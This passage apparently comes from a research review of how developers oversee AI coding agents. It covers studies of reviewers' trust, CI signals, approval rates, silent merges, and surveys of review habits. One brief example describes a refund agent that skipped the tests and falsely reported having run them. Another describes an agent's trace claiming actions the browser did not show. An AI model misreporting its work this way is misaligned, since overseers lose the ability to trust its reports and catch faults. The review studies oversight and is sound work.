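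Plain-language comments describing an assertion did not improve accuracy, even when they were exact. Participants were significantly less accurate with comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions than with exact comments. They judged 54% of assertions correctly with these incomplete comments and 63% with no comment, although this comparison is only descriptive. They were also more confident with incomplete comments than with none (4.25 against 3.99). Agents' summaries could have a similar effect because they leave out most of what the agent did, but participants here judged single lines of code rather than whole changes.

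Participants who correctly rejected a bad assertion took 123 seconds on average, and those who wrongly accepted one took 97. These times don't include repairs, so they are better evidence than Dissanayake and colleagues' figures for the idea that people who detect a fault spend longer examining it. But some of the extra time may have gone into confirming a suspicion. In a follow-up, ten programmers thought aloud and often built a counterexample when they judged an assertion to be wrong, but usually after they had begun to doubt it.

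All the assertions came from language models, so the experiment can't show whether people accepted wrong ones because they trusted AI or because a logical error is hard to see. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) describes an eye-tracking experiment that addresses trust more directly. Reviewers read four Python files of about 77 lines each. Some saw sections labelled as the work of a fictional AI tool, and others saw the same sections without the label. Reviewers spent more time on labelled code but scrutinised it no differently, which suggests that believing an AI wrote the code did not make them careless.

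### Reading an agent's trace

A reviewer who is still unsure after looking at the diff and the tests can check the execution trace. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how well people find errors in these traces. Their agent operated a web browser and did not write code. Each of their three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

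In the first study, the participants found the traces long and repetitive, and missed small errors with large effects. One participant, who was ordering food, read in the trace that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the browser showed only two. The trace mixed screenshots with the agent's descriptions of its own actions, so the descriptions were a proxy signal for the rest of the trace. A code reviewer faces the same problem if she reads an agent's commentary between commands instead of the output of the commands.

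The researchers then tried three shorter displays. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. Each display was tested on different tasks, which may account for some of the differences. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. The flowchart made the process easy to follow but could hide a mistake within a step.

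The third study compared the original display with a new one that combined the list of requirements with the full trace and added highlights and links. Participants judged 77.1% of answers correctly with the new display and 72.9% with the old, or 37 and 35 out of 48. Going by the published averages, they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the slight gain did not come from catching more errors. But their confidence in the wrong answers they accepted was higher with the new display, at 4.82 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.64. With so few cases, the size of this increase is very uncertain.

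The new display put a green check mark beside each requirement that the agent had met according to its trace, so an error in the trace could produce a wrong check mark. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these marks contributed to the false confidence, but they changed too many other features to isolate the effect. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite another comparison, in which the way people supervised computer-use agents had more effect on how many problematic actions they were exposed to than on how well they corrected those actions.

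### Showing or hiding the CI result

Tufano and colleagues list ten controlled experiments on code review up to 2024, including their own. None of them varied whether reviewers saw a CI result, and the later experiments did not either. Dissanayake and colleagues gave every participant a check, while *Same Scrutiny, More Time* gave participants no tests so that they would concentrate on reading the code. None of these experiments therefore measured the direct effect of a green check on how people review code.

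Measuring the effect of a green check would require giving reviewers the same change with the same silent defect and randomly choosing who sees a green check and who sees no result. Giving half of each group a long queue would also let researchers compare over-trust and displacement as explanations. If over-trust is a cause, reviewers who see the green check should miss the defect more often even when the queue is short. If displacement is a cause, reviewers with a long queue should miss it more often even without a green check. Both could be true, and a long queue might make the green check more harmful.

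The nearest evidence comes from projects that introduced CI at different times. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions*, compared reviews in six open-source projects before and after each adopted GitHub's automation service. Reviewers commented much less on test code afterwards, as one would expect if they relied on the automated test runs instead of checking the tests themselves. However, the projects were not randomly assigned to adopt the service, and a reviewer who writes no comment may still have read the tests.

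## What repository records show

GitHub and similar sites keep the comments, verdicts and timestamps of reviews people did in their normal work, with other pull requests waiting and real users affected. Researchers can use these records to study hundreds or thousands of reviewers instead of a few dozen. They can't plant defects or hide the CI result from half of the reviewers, so they compare reviews before and after changes that happened anyway, such as a project adopting CI or a reviewer gaining experience with coding agents.

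### Before and after CI

Many open-source projects adopted CI in the 2010s, when people still wrote nearly all the code. *The silent helper* (Cassee, Vasilescu and Serebrenik, 2020) studied 685 GitHub projects that had adopted Travis CI, then the most popular CI service on the site. Developers discussed pull requests less after CI arrived, although one might expect CI to free reviewers for harder questions that no automated check can answer. Updates to pull requests did not fall correspondingly, so Cassee and colleagues concluded that developers were doing the same amount of work with less communication.

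Less discussion is not necessarily harmful. Vasilescu and Yu found in 2015 that teams using CI merged more contributions from outsiders with no observable drop in code quality, though silent defects might have gone undetected.

Projects also change as they get older, which makes it hard to attribute a change to CI. *Studying the impact of CI on pull request delivery time*, a replication of earlier work on how quickly projects deliver merged changes, therefore added a control group of projects that never introduced CI. Delivery did not speed up in that group. Other researchers estimate the trend before adoption and check whether the months afterwards depart from it.

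Wessel, Serebrenik and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Adopting Code Review Bots on Pull Requests to OSS Projects*, used this second approach for a different proxy signal. They studied 1,466 open-source projects that had adopted a bot which comments on each pull request. In all but four projects the bot was Codecov or Coveralls, both of which report test coverage. For each measure of activity *y*, they fitted a model to the year before adoption and the year after:

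*log(y) = α + β × month + γ × adopted + δ × months since adoption + controls*

The variable *adopted* is 0 before a project adopts the bot and 1 afterwards, so γ is the jump at adoption and δ is the change in the monthly trend. After adoption, projects merged more pull requests and rejected fewer. Merging took longer, and comments on merged pull requests declined over time.

The decline in comments was small. For merged pull requests, γ was 0.018 and δ was −0.003, so the typical number of comments a year after adoption was about 2% below the earlier trend (0.018 − 12 × 0.003 = −0.018). The model also holds the time to merge constant. Since merging took longer after adoption, and slow pull requests attract more comments, the raw number of comments may not have fallen. It rose in CakePHP, one of two projects that Wessel and colleagues first examined individually. *Effects of Adopting Code Review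 Bots on Pull Requests to OSS Projects* (2021), a commentary on the study from It Will Never Work in Theory, points out that the researchers also had no access to email or chat.

Wessel and colleagues suggest that pull requests may have taken longer to merge because contributors needed time to write the tests the bot required, or because maintainers had more pull requests ready for review than before. In the second case, an automated signal would have added to reviewers' workload by making more changes look ready.

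### Passing and failing builds

In *Impact of Continuous Integration on Code Reviews*, Rahman and Roy (2017) analysed 578,000 automated builds of pull requests from more than 1,000 projects and concluded that passing builds encourage more code review than failing ones. That would count against the idea that reviewers look less closely once they see that the build has passed.

Their conclusion rests largely on counts, and the data contain more than four times as many passing builds as failing ones. Review comments appeared on 41.0% of passing builds (164,174 of 400,747) and 41.3% of failing ones (39,025 of 94,571), so whether the tests passed or failed made almost no difference to whether anyone commented. Builds that stopped with an error had comments less often (34.5%). The test result may have affected what reviewers wrote, since a comment on a failing build can simply ask the author to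 fix it.

Rahman and Roy also report better reviews in projects with frequent builds, measuring quality by the number of comments. The quarter of projects that built most often averaged 1.50 comments per build, compared with 0.84 in the quarter that built least often. Projects that build often may have more people available to comment.

Zampetti, Bavota and colleagues (2019), in *A Study on the Interplay between Pull Request Review and Continuous Integration*, examined 64,865 pull request discussions in 69 projects. Developers were more likely to merge a pull request if its build had passed, but other aspects of the process influenced the decision more. The 13 developers who answered a survey described cases in which a team can merge despite a failed build, such as when the failure is only a minor warning from a tool that inspects the code without running it.

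Zampetti and colleagues' examples show that these developers questioned failed checks instead of blindly obeying CI. The examples are weak evidence that they also questioned passes, because merging despite a failed check requires finding out why it failed, while a pass can be accepted without any investigation.

### Reviews of test code

Someone who relies on passing tests has particular reason to review the tests themselves. Reviewers neglected tests even before GitHub introduced its automation service, Actions, in 2019. An earlier study, which Sun and colleagues set out to replicate, found that test files were as prone to defects as other files but received less discussion. Sun and colleagues studied six projects. When a pull request changed both test files and production files, which contain the program itself, reviewers commented on 27% of the test files and 36% of the production files.

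Sun and colleagues report a further drop in relative attention to test files after projects adopted GitHub Actions, but this result depends on excluding one of the six projects. They divided the odds that a production file received a comment by the odds for a test file, so a higher ratio means relatively less attention to tests. Across all six projects, this ratio did not change significantly at adoption (*p* = 0.537). Without VSCode, where only 236 of 24,796 review comments concerned test files, the ratio rose by about 39% at adoption (*p* = 0.007), with no clear trend afterwards. VSCode is an unusual project, but they excluded it after seeing the first result, so the second deserves less confidence than its *p*-value suggests.

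In a project-by-project analysis, comments on test files fell clearly in Pandas and Spark. In Flink, VSCode and TensorFlow, the median share of test files with a comment was at or near zero both before and after adoption, so it had little room to fall. Where reviewers began barely changed. Their first comment was on a test file in 25.4% of pull requests before adoption and 26.0% afterwards.

Adopting GitHub Actions also doesn't always mean adopting CI, because a project may have run the same tests on another service beforehand. Its reviewers would then already have seen green checks before the switch, so the comparison would underestimate the effect of CI.

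### Why people might comment less

Even a clear fall in comments can have two different explanations. Suppose a reviewer at the web shop used to leave five comments on a typical pull request, three about formatting and two about what the code does. CI now reports the formatting problems before she sees the change. If she reads as carefully as before, she leaves two comments, a fall of 60%. If she has started to skim and notices only one of the two remaining problems, the fall is 80%. A researcher who sees only the totals can't tell how much of either fall is due to CI doing part of her work and how much to her reading less closely.

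If CI removed only trivial remarks, serious ones should make up a larger share of those that remain. Sun and colleagues classified 385 comments on test code from before projects adopted GitHub Actions and 385 from after. About 28 of the earlier comments pointed out defects, compared with about 14 of the later ones. Suggestions for improving working code hardly changed, going from about 217 to about 205.

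This could mean that reviewers scrutinized the code less, or that they had fewer test failures left to mention because GitHub Actions runs the tests and reports failures itself. The classification can't distinguish between these explanations because its defect category included warnings that a test would fail. The overall mix of topics did not change significantly (*p* = 0.184).

### Four hundred reviewers of agent-written code

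In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), Yu, Jia and colleagues studied whether individual reviewers become more lenient as they gain experience with coding agents. They used AIDev, a public collection of agent-written pull requests on GitHub, and selected the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests in projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. These people submitted 11,429 reviews over about seven months, ending in July 2025. Most of the pull requests came from GitHub Copilot, Devin, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor.

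The researchers put each person's reviews in chronological order and, for one comparison, split them into an earlier and a later half. For another, they pooled everyone's reviews and sorted them into ten groups, from the reviewers' first reviews to their latest.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approve | 27.9% | 42.4% | First and last tenth |
| Reviews that approve | 30.1% | 36.8% | First and second half |
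| Reviews that request changes | 11.2% | 5.6% | First and last tenth |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 | First and last tenth |
| Median hours from opening to review | 3.9 | 13.5 | First and second half |

For approvals, comparing halves is more reliable than comparing tenths, because every reviewer appears in both halves. Approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28% and stayed the same for 20%. The change between the first and last tenths is larger partly because they are the extremes. The paper also does not make clear whether the tenths are based on each reviewer's relative progress or on the number of reviews they had done. If they are based on the number of reviews, the last tenth contains only the busiest reviewers, and some of the 14.5-point rise could reflect differences between people.

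Yu and colleagues found that the median size of a pull request hardly changed, so the later ones weren't easier merely because they were shorter. They also fitted a model for each of 343 reviewers to separate the effect of experience from that of the calendar date. Approvals rose with experience and had little relation to the date. This separation is fragile, because experience and date always increase together for any one reviewer, and half of the reviewers had contributed 17 reviews or fewer.

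The researchers collected 11,415 reviews of pull requests written by people to find out whether the same projects had become more lenient towards everyone. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' pull requests in 30.7% of reviews and people's in 37.8%. By June, the approval rate for people had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agents was about ten percentage points higher.

That comparison makes general leniency an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't follow the same individuals. Although 728 people had reviewed both kinds of pull request, only 26 had reviewed enough agent-written ones in both periods to compare each person's reviews over time. Approvals of human-written code fell, perhaps because developers had begun to give their simpler tasks to agents and to write only the harder changes themselves. Approvals would then rise for agents and fall for people even if reviewers applied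 the same standards throughout.

Yu and colleagues considered three explanations: reviewers learned that agents' code deserved more trust, a growing backlog pushed them towards approval, or habit led them to stop inspecting the code closely. The researchers favour habit combined with a growing workload, or, in this report's terms, a combination of over-trust and displacement.

### Other explanations for the same figures

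The approval rate is the share of reviews that are approvals, and one pull request can receive several reviews. If a reviewer comments twice on a pull request and then approves it, one of her three reviews is an approval. If she comments only once before approving it, her approval rate rises from 33% to 50%, though she approves the pull request in both cases. The observed rise, from one approval in every 3.6 reviews to one in 2.4, could therefore have happened without anyone approving a pull request they would once have refused. Reviewers may be commenting fewer times because they are less careful or because the code is better.

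The fall in comments is the main evidence that reviewers inspected less, and it may follow from the rise in approvals, which need no text. Let *A* be the share of reviews that approve, *k* the average number of line comments on an approval and *m* the average on any other review. The average over all reviews is then

*comments per review = A × k + (1 − A) × m*

If approvals carry no line comments (*k* = 0), the first tenth's average of 1.01 requires *m* to be 1.40, because 72.1% of its reviews were not approvals. If *m* stays at 1.40 and the share of approvals rises to 42.4%, the average falls to 0.81, close to the 0.79 that Yu and colleagues observed. The change in verdicts could therefore account for almost the whole fall, even if reviewers commented as much as before on everything they did not approve. If approvals carry an average of 0.3 comments instead, the change in verdicts would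 still account for about two-thirds of the fall.

Yu and colleagues also found that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to write fewer comments (rank correlation −0.56). They treat this as support for habituation, but the same arithmetic would produce this correlation. A better test would compare the comments on early and late approvals or, better still, the faults reviewers missed in each.

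The delay before a review includes waiting as well as reading. Yu and colleagues take the longer delays as a sign of a growing backlog, but they don't report how many pull requests each reviewer had waiting. Reviewers' delays and approvals were almost unrelated (average correlation 0.08), so the data are weak evidence that the backlog led reviewers to approve.

The biggest gap in the records is the quality of the code. All four main agents received updates in 2025, and if their code improved, reviewers had good reason to approve more of it. A team that has used an agent for months may also give it more suitable tasks and clearer instructions, which can improve the code that reviewers see. Approvals would then rise with experience, as Yu and colleagues observed, without any reviewer becoming less careful.

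A reviewer who had rationally come to trust the agents would read less as well as approve more, because some readings stop being worth her time when code with good signals contains fewer faults. This contradicts the paper's claim that she would approve more but inspect just as thoroughly. She would be over-trusting only if her reading fell by more than the improvement in the code justified.

The results for individual agents don't resolve the question either. Approval rates rose by 9.1 percentage points for Copilot, 3.8 for Devin and 1.8 for Codex, and fell by 1.4 for Cursor, but only Copilot's rise is clearly distinguishable from zero. Among people who had reviewed code from more than one agent, the rates rose by around nine points for Copilot, Devin and Codex alike. A general change in the reviewers would explain this similarity, but so would improvement in all three agents.

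The study therefore provides good evidence that reviewers' verdicts changed, but much weaker evidence that they examined the code less. Its data end in July 2025, and the agents have kept changing for more than a year since then. The data also cover only public projects, and code review at companies may differ, since Chen and Stratton found more comments per review after firms adopted coding agents.

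### Merges with no reviewer on record

Many agent-written pull requests have no human response on record. Soualhi and Suleiman call a merge silent if nobody except the author reviewed the pull request or commented on it. Among merged agent-written pull requests from June and July 2025, they found that 79% of the 21,855 in the AIDev collection and 49% of the 2,570 in the MOSAIC-3M collection were merged silently. Codex accounted for 90% of the silent merges in AIDev, so the 79% figure mostly reflects how people use one agent.

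Soualhi and Suleiman mainly asked whether reviewers respond differently when an agent changes deployment files along with application code. Deployment files control how a program is built, tested and put into use. Pull requests that change both kinds of file tend to be larger, which could affect how people review them, so the researchers matched each one with a pull request that changed only application code. The two had to come from the same agent, concern a similar part of a program in a similar group of languages, and change nearly the same number of application files. They also had to either both change tests or both leave them unchanged.

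This produced 687 pairs in AIDev and 80 in MOSAIC-3M. The researchers matched human-written pull requests in the same way. The table gives the share of each group that people merged silently.

| Pull requests | Application code only | Application code and deployment files |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, AIDev (687 pairs) | 47.2% | 43.1% |
| Agents, MOSAIC-3M (80 pairs) | 42.5% | 56.2% |
| People, MOSAIC-3M (79 pairs) | 21.5% | 19.0% |

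Pull requests with deployment files were slightly less likely to merge silently in the larger collection. They were more likely to do so in the smaller one, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.052). The range of 43.1% to 56.2% shows that people often merge such changes without any recorded outside review, even though a passing check means little if the agent has edited it. Because the two collections differ in direction, the range isn't evidence that people are more careless with deployment files than with other code.

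The difference between agents and people is more consistent. It may arise because project owners use agents for their own work and merge the results without asking anyone, so Soualhi and Suleiman looked only at 2,232 merged pull requests from outside contributors without permission to change the project directly. In this group, 82.7% of people's pull requests received an outside review, compared with 63.6% of agents'. After adjustment for size, changes to tests and the project's popularity, the odds of a review were 64% lower for agents.

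The matching supports a causal conclusion only if the paired pull requests differ in no other way that affects review. Soualhi and Suleiman could not match pull requests by purpose, so an urgent repair may be paired with a routine new feature. They also discarded about 30% of the pull requests with deployment files in AIDev and 34% in MOSAIC-3M, including the largest changes, because these had no partner of similar size. They compared agents with people using statistical adjustment rather than matched pairs, and some of the human-written pull requests may contain unlabelled AI code.

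The data also exclude pull requests that reviewers inspected and rejected, because the researchers included only merged ones. AIDev lacked file lists for 5,004 (94.5%) of the merged pull requests from Claude Code.

Soualhi and Suleiman describe silent merges as bypassing human inspection, which goes further than their data. A developer who gives an agent a task may read the whole diff before she opens or merges the pull request, but her reading would leave no trace, and the researchers excluded comments by authors on their own pull requests. Outside contributors can't merge their own changes, so somebody with permission normally had to accept them and may have read the code and had no comments.

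Timing roughly indicates how much reading was possible. Silent merges of agent-written changes to both kinds of file took a median of 26 minutes in AIDev and 31 in MOSAIC-3M, long enough to read a small change if somebody began at once. When people did leave a comment or review, the median was 49.8 hours in AIDev and 15.6 in MOSAIC-3M, but most of that time was probably spent waiting.

Soualhi and Suleiman also estimate that deployment files delay merging. In AIDev, the median time to merge was 16.6 hours for pull requests with deployment files and 3.5 hours for those without, but the median difference within a pair was only 0.84 hours. The larger gap seems to come from a minority of pull requests with very long delays. They found no significant delay in MOSAIC-3M.

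### When only software comments

Some pull requests receive comments only from software. Chowdhury and Ferdous (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, studied 3,109 agent-written pull requests from AIDev that had comments from automated reviewers, people or both. They focused on the 2,456 that had comments on the code but no recorded approval, request for changes or dismissal, because only this group contained pull requests with no human comments.

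| Who commented | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewers only | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% | 19.9% |
| Mostly automated reviewers | 117 | 63.2% | 14.5% | 22.2% |
| Equal numbers | 604 | 61.1% | 21.2% | 17.7% |
| Mostly people | 278 | 68.0% | 14.7% | 17.3% |
| People only | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% | 10.0% |

Chowdhury and Ferdous conclude that automated reviewers can't replace people, but the lower merge rate alone doesn't establish this. People may ignore a pull request because nobody wants the change, which leaves it with only automated comments and little chance of being merged. The low rate would then reflect the project's lack of interest, whatever the quality of the automated review. And if the unmerged changes were bad, a low merge rate would be a good result.

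They also argue that useless automated comments contribute to abandonment. They searched the comments on the 98 closed pull requests with only automated reviewers for words associated with serious problems, such as crashes and security faults, and checked the matches by hand. In 60% of these pull requests, fewer than about a third of the comments counted as useful. But they did not score the comments on the 127 pull requests that people merged, so the comments on abandoned changes may have been no worse than those on merged ones. The automated reviewers included security scanners, one of which reviewed 36 of the 98 pull requests, so the result isn't only about AI models that write reviews.

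The 127 merged pull requests are more relevant than the 98 closed ones to the question of who reads the code, because they appear to have been merged with no human review. However, Chowdhury and Ferdous started from a table of comments on specific lines and added the verdicts of the reviews that contained them. A person who clicked "Approve" without commenting on a line would not appear in that table. Some of the 127 may therefore have had a human approval, and the method leaves out wordless approvals, which are the hardest to interpret.

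The same problem affects an industry figure that Chowdhury and Ferdous set out to test. Qodo, which sells a code review tool, reported in 2025 that 80% of pull requests receive no human comments when a team uses AI review. People may have read many of these pull requests without commenting.

There is also some evidence that developers don't simply follow automated reviewers' advice. In an analysis that Chowdhury and Ferdous cite, developers acted on 60% of comments from people but only 0.9% to 19.2% of those from automated reviewers, depending on the tool. This looks more like disuse than automation bias, although these figures don't separate good advice from bad.

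All three studies of agent-written code use the AIDev dataset, so their results are not independent. If AIDev over-represents a particular agent or type of project, all three may be biased in the same way.

### Merge rates and reversed changes

A steady merge rate shows that approvals kept up with *G*, the number of changes arriving, but not that *H*, the number reviewers could properly verify, did too. Managers sometimes look at later outcomes like this one for reassurance that review still works. If a team produces twice as many changes and still merges the same share of them, its reviewers have accepted twice as many changes. The merge rate would be the same whether they spent more hours on review, needed less time for each change because the code was clearer, or read less of the code.

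A steady rate of reversed changes seems more reassuring, because developers usually reverse a change after something has gone wrong. Let *q* be the share of submitted changes that are faulty, *c* the share of those faults that reviewers catch, and *v* the share of the remaining faults that somebody notices and deals with by reversing the change. If reviewers let through all the sound changes and the team reverses only faulty ones, then

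*reversed changes as a share of submissions = q × (1 − c) × v*

Suppose that 8% of changes are faulty, reviewers catch half of the faults, and the team later reverses half of those that get through, or 2% of all changes. If the agents improve so that only 5% of changes are faulty, but reviewers now catch only 20% of the faults, the team still reverses 2%. The reversal rate doesn't show that reviewers have become much less effective, because the improvement in the code offsets the decline in review.

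The fall in reversed changes that Pichai cited after Google launched Argon has this ambiguity. It makes a sudden rise in obvious faults unlikely and may well mean that the code improved, but it doesn't show whether engineers read the code as closely as before. Many silent defects also take longer than the four weeks he described to come to light, and a team may then fix them with a new change instead of reversing the old one. If the web shop discovered the refund fault after six months, a developer would probably add the missing limit, and the records would still show the original pull request as approved and never reversed.

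## Interviews, surveys and cases of approval without reading

GitHub's records show that someone approved a change, but not why, so researchers have also asked developers what they do before they accept an agent's work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All used coding agents at work at least weekly, and 13 had seven or more years of programming experience. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

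These developers mostly described checking the output of agents they had instructed themselves, so they had an advantage over a colleague who sees only the finished pull request: they knew what they had asked for. Some read everything. One approved every line of serious software individually, because other people's decisions relied on the developer knowing how the code worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration.

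### Four rules of thumb

Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four rules of thumb that developers used to avoid a full reading. The first was to treat the agent's plan as an accurate account of its work. One developer read the plan and looked at the result but said, "I don't care what it does in between." The agent writes its plan before it does the work, so the plan can't show whether the agent followed it. The refund agent in the earlier example planned to run the tests, skipped them and reported that it had run them.

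Developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One said that test results were easier to review than code. Another proposed that nobody would need to look at the source code if people took full responsibility for the test cases. People would then judge the expected results, *e(x)*, instead of the code, which would work only if the tests covered every input that mattered. Programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment were poor at judging how many bugs an assertion could detect, which is a reason to doubt that this approach would work.

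A third habit was spot-checking. Before submitting code, one developer glanced over the names and inputs of all the functions and asked the agent about any that looked unnecessary. They also compared the agent's changes with the reasons it gave for them, to check that it "did the right thing based on what it said". This comparison can expose an agent that contradicts itself, but not one that has consistently misunderstood the task. In the refund case, a glance at the function names would probably not have revealed the missing limit, because it belonged inside a function.

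Finally, developers trusted agents on subjects they didn't know. One had never used a software library and said that in such cases they "usually will have to trust the model". Another released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line, and the lines "looked legit", but they didn't know Go well enough to judge the code with much confidence.

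One developer gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt more confident when their answers were similar. Such agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right if the agents tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of two agents wrongly answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the code limits partial refunds, one time in five. If their errors are independent, both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%, so 5.9% of the answers they agree on are wrong. If each agent is wrong in half the cases where the other is wrong, 12.5% of the shared answers are wrong. If they always err together, the figure is 20%, the same as for one agent alone. Two agents that read the same ambiguous issue may well misread it in the same way.

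The two researchers initially disagreed about whether these rules were risky shortcuts or ways of coping. They went back to the interviews and settled on a description that combined both views, calling the rules imperfect but necessary shortcuts to a good-enough review. Their disagreement resembles the one between over-trust and displacement, and 17 interviews can't resolve it. The developers were working on fairly small tasks at well-funded companies, and nobody measured how much time they had or how many faults they missed.

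### Trust, time and expertise

Many more practitioners have given their reasons in public. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, collected 38,709 articles and Reddit threads about code review and analysed a sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. A language model labelled the passages, and the researchers combined the labels into a causal theory with 26 factors and 67 links. They present the theory as a set of claims for others to test. Software vendors and early adopters write a disproportionate share of such posts, and AI may have written some of them, so the number of posts that make a claim does not show how often the claim is true.

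Several of the reasons concern trust. In the interviews, developers relied on plans and passing tests because they believed these showed what they needed to know. In the posts, the code's appearance also encouraged trust. AI-written code is often tidy and idiomatic, and according to the theory, this makes reviewers look less closely and miss more. One practitioner complained of senior developers who approved code that "looks idiomatic but hides subtle bugs". The theory holds that scepticism has the opposite effect but makes reviews take longer.

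Other reasons concern time. One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees said that following and criticising every step an agent took was "not scalable if I have to move fast". Another said that each correction meant reviewing the code again, because the agent might have changed something elsewhere. In the posts, practitioners most often responded to a heavy load by reading less closely, and one writer described an engineer with 200 AI-written pull requests in a sprint (typically two weeks) as "skimming, not reading". Practitioners also wrote that long hours of review wore them out.

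Lack of expertise is harder to assign to either explanation. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe deference to agents on unfamiliar subjects as both a sign of automation bias and "trust by necessity". If a developer had a free hour and could have learned enough about an unfamiliar library in that time, accepting the agent's word was over-trust. If learning it would have taken a month, the developer lacked capacity in Romanchuk and Bondar's sense. The posts describe the related problem that nobody may know why an agent wrote the code as it did. A reviewer can ask a colleague to explain a design, but she may have to work out the reasons for agent-written code herself.

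Agarwal and colleagues also propose that the three kinds of reason reinforce one another. Under heavy load, reviewers do shallow reviews and learn less about the code, which makes them less able to review the next change. This is the same loss of practice that could lower *H* in the capacity model. The theory does not include an estimate of how fast it happens.

People can also have more than one reason. The developer who preferred test results to code was saving time, but presumably also had some trust in the tests. Interviewees may not know which reason weighed more, and it is easier to tell a researcher that they were too busy than to admit they assumed the code was fine.

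### What reviewers say they require

If most reviewers simply trusted AI-written code, they should say so when asked. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries matching questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. About half had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports further answers from what is evidently the same survey, since the respondents' numbers, countries and experience match exactly, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

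Most respondents (65%) said they had less initial trust in AI-written pull requests than in human-written ones, while 11% had more. When asked what most often convinced them that they had checked a change enough, 41% named tests of the risky behaviour for human-written code, compared with 24% for AI-written code. The share who needed to reason through all the critical cases themselves was 29% for human-written code and 55% for AI-written code. More respondents said they ran or inspected tests when checking difficult logic in AI-written code than in human-written code. They used tests to investigate AI-written code but were less willing to accept passing tests as a reason to approve it.

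Some reviewers (15%) said that one way they verified difficult logic in AI-written code was to trust it if the tests passed. However, 53% said they sometimes verified a human's code by trusting the author's reasoning, so reviewers took shortcuts before agents arrived, and may have taken more of them then than they do now.

One question, which came close to describing displacement, asked reviewers what they would do if part of a change was probably not wrong but they couldn't verify it in the time available. For AI-written code, 44% would block the change until the doubt was resolved, 29% would ask for specific evidence and 17% would ask another reviewer. Only 5.5% would approve it and note the uncertainty, compared with 20% for human-written code. These answers suggest that overloaded reviewers would let the queue grow rather than approve what they haven't understood, which Romanchuk and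 Bondar treat as unlikely. But respondents knew which part was in doubt, whereas a reviewer who skims a change may never notice the part she should doubt.

The survey also asked how likely respondents were to accept a change without further explanation if it had passed CI. The table gives the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

| Type of change | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
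| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| New tests for existing behaviour | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Restructuring meant to preserve behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Code that runs several operations at once | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Login and security | 8.4% | 5.4% |
| Complex new features | 11.7% | 7.5% |

The type of change made more difference than who wrote it. Respondents who would accept a spelling correction without an explanation, but not a security change, are treating a pass as strong evidence for the first and weak evidence for the second, as a reviewer with a good idea of *p* would. The refund limit is a permission rule, so few of them would have accepted it without an explanation. However, accepting a change without asking for an explanation does not mean accepting it unread. The gap between the columns may also overstate the effect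 of AI authorship, because the AI question always came second and specified a *human* explanation.

The figure for new tests is more worrying because these tests help determine whether later changes get a green check. Over 60% would probably accept AI-written tests without further explanation. A test that treats a wrong result as correct or omits partial refunds does no visible damage when someone merges it.

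Rahman and colleagues also found that 67% of respondents required CI or the tests to pass before they would start reviewing an AI-written pull request. Used this way, a passing check is a condition for starting the review and doesn't replace reading the code. Respondents had reason to want fewer pull requests to reach them, since 78% said the number needing review had risen after AI-written ones became common.

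These answers all describe what people believe they do, or would like to be seen doing. The researchers recruited mainly by emailing open-source developers and through LinkedIn, and people with strong views on AI-written code may have been more likely to reply. Evidence from GitHub is mixed on whether reviewers are as strict as they say. Yu and colleagues found that reviewers approved more as they gained experience with agents. But Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards the rate for human-written ones, about 14%, by early 2026.

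### How common shallow review is

Two industry surveys asked more directly how thoroughly developers check AI-written code. Each is tied to a vendor that profits if readers conclude that people can't keep up. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe by LeadDev, a publisher and events company for software managers. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored it.

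In the LeadDev survey, 82% said that developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-written code before merging it. However, 58% said they understood the intent of the code but not every detail, and another 11% said they were mostly checking that it ran and passed its tests. The 11% were describing approval based on proxy signals. The 58% are harder to classify, because they may have understood the code well enough to approve it, or may have taken its intent straight from the agent's summary. Manual review rates are therefore weak evidence of how closely anyone reads the code.

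Other answers point to shortages of both time and knowledge. Of the respondents, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 67% said that pull requests had become larger. Only 18% said that reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change would affect the rest of the system, and 68% said that reviewers did not consistently know which changes needed closer scrutiny. This last figure suggests that many overloaded reviewers could not reliably pick out the riskiest changes to read.

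Sonar, which sells software that scans code for faults, surveyed more than 1,100 developers about their work with AI and published the results in January 2026 as the *State of Code Developer Survey*. 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct, yet only 48% said they always checked it before committing it (saving it to the project's history). If both figures describe the same respondents, 52% did not always check the code and only 4% fully trusted it, so at least 48% neither fully trusted it nor always checked it.

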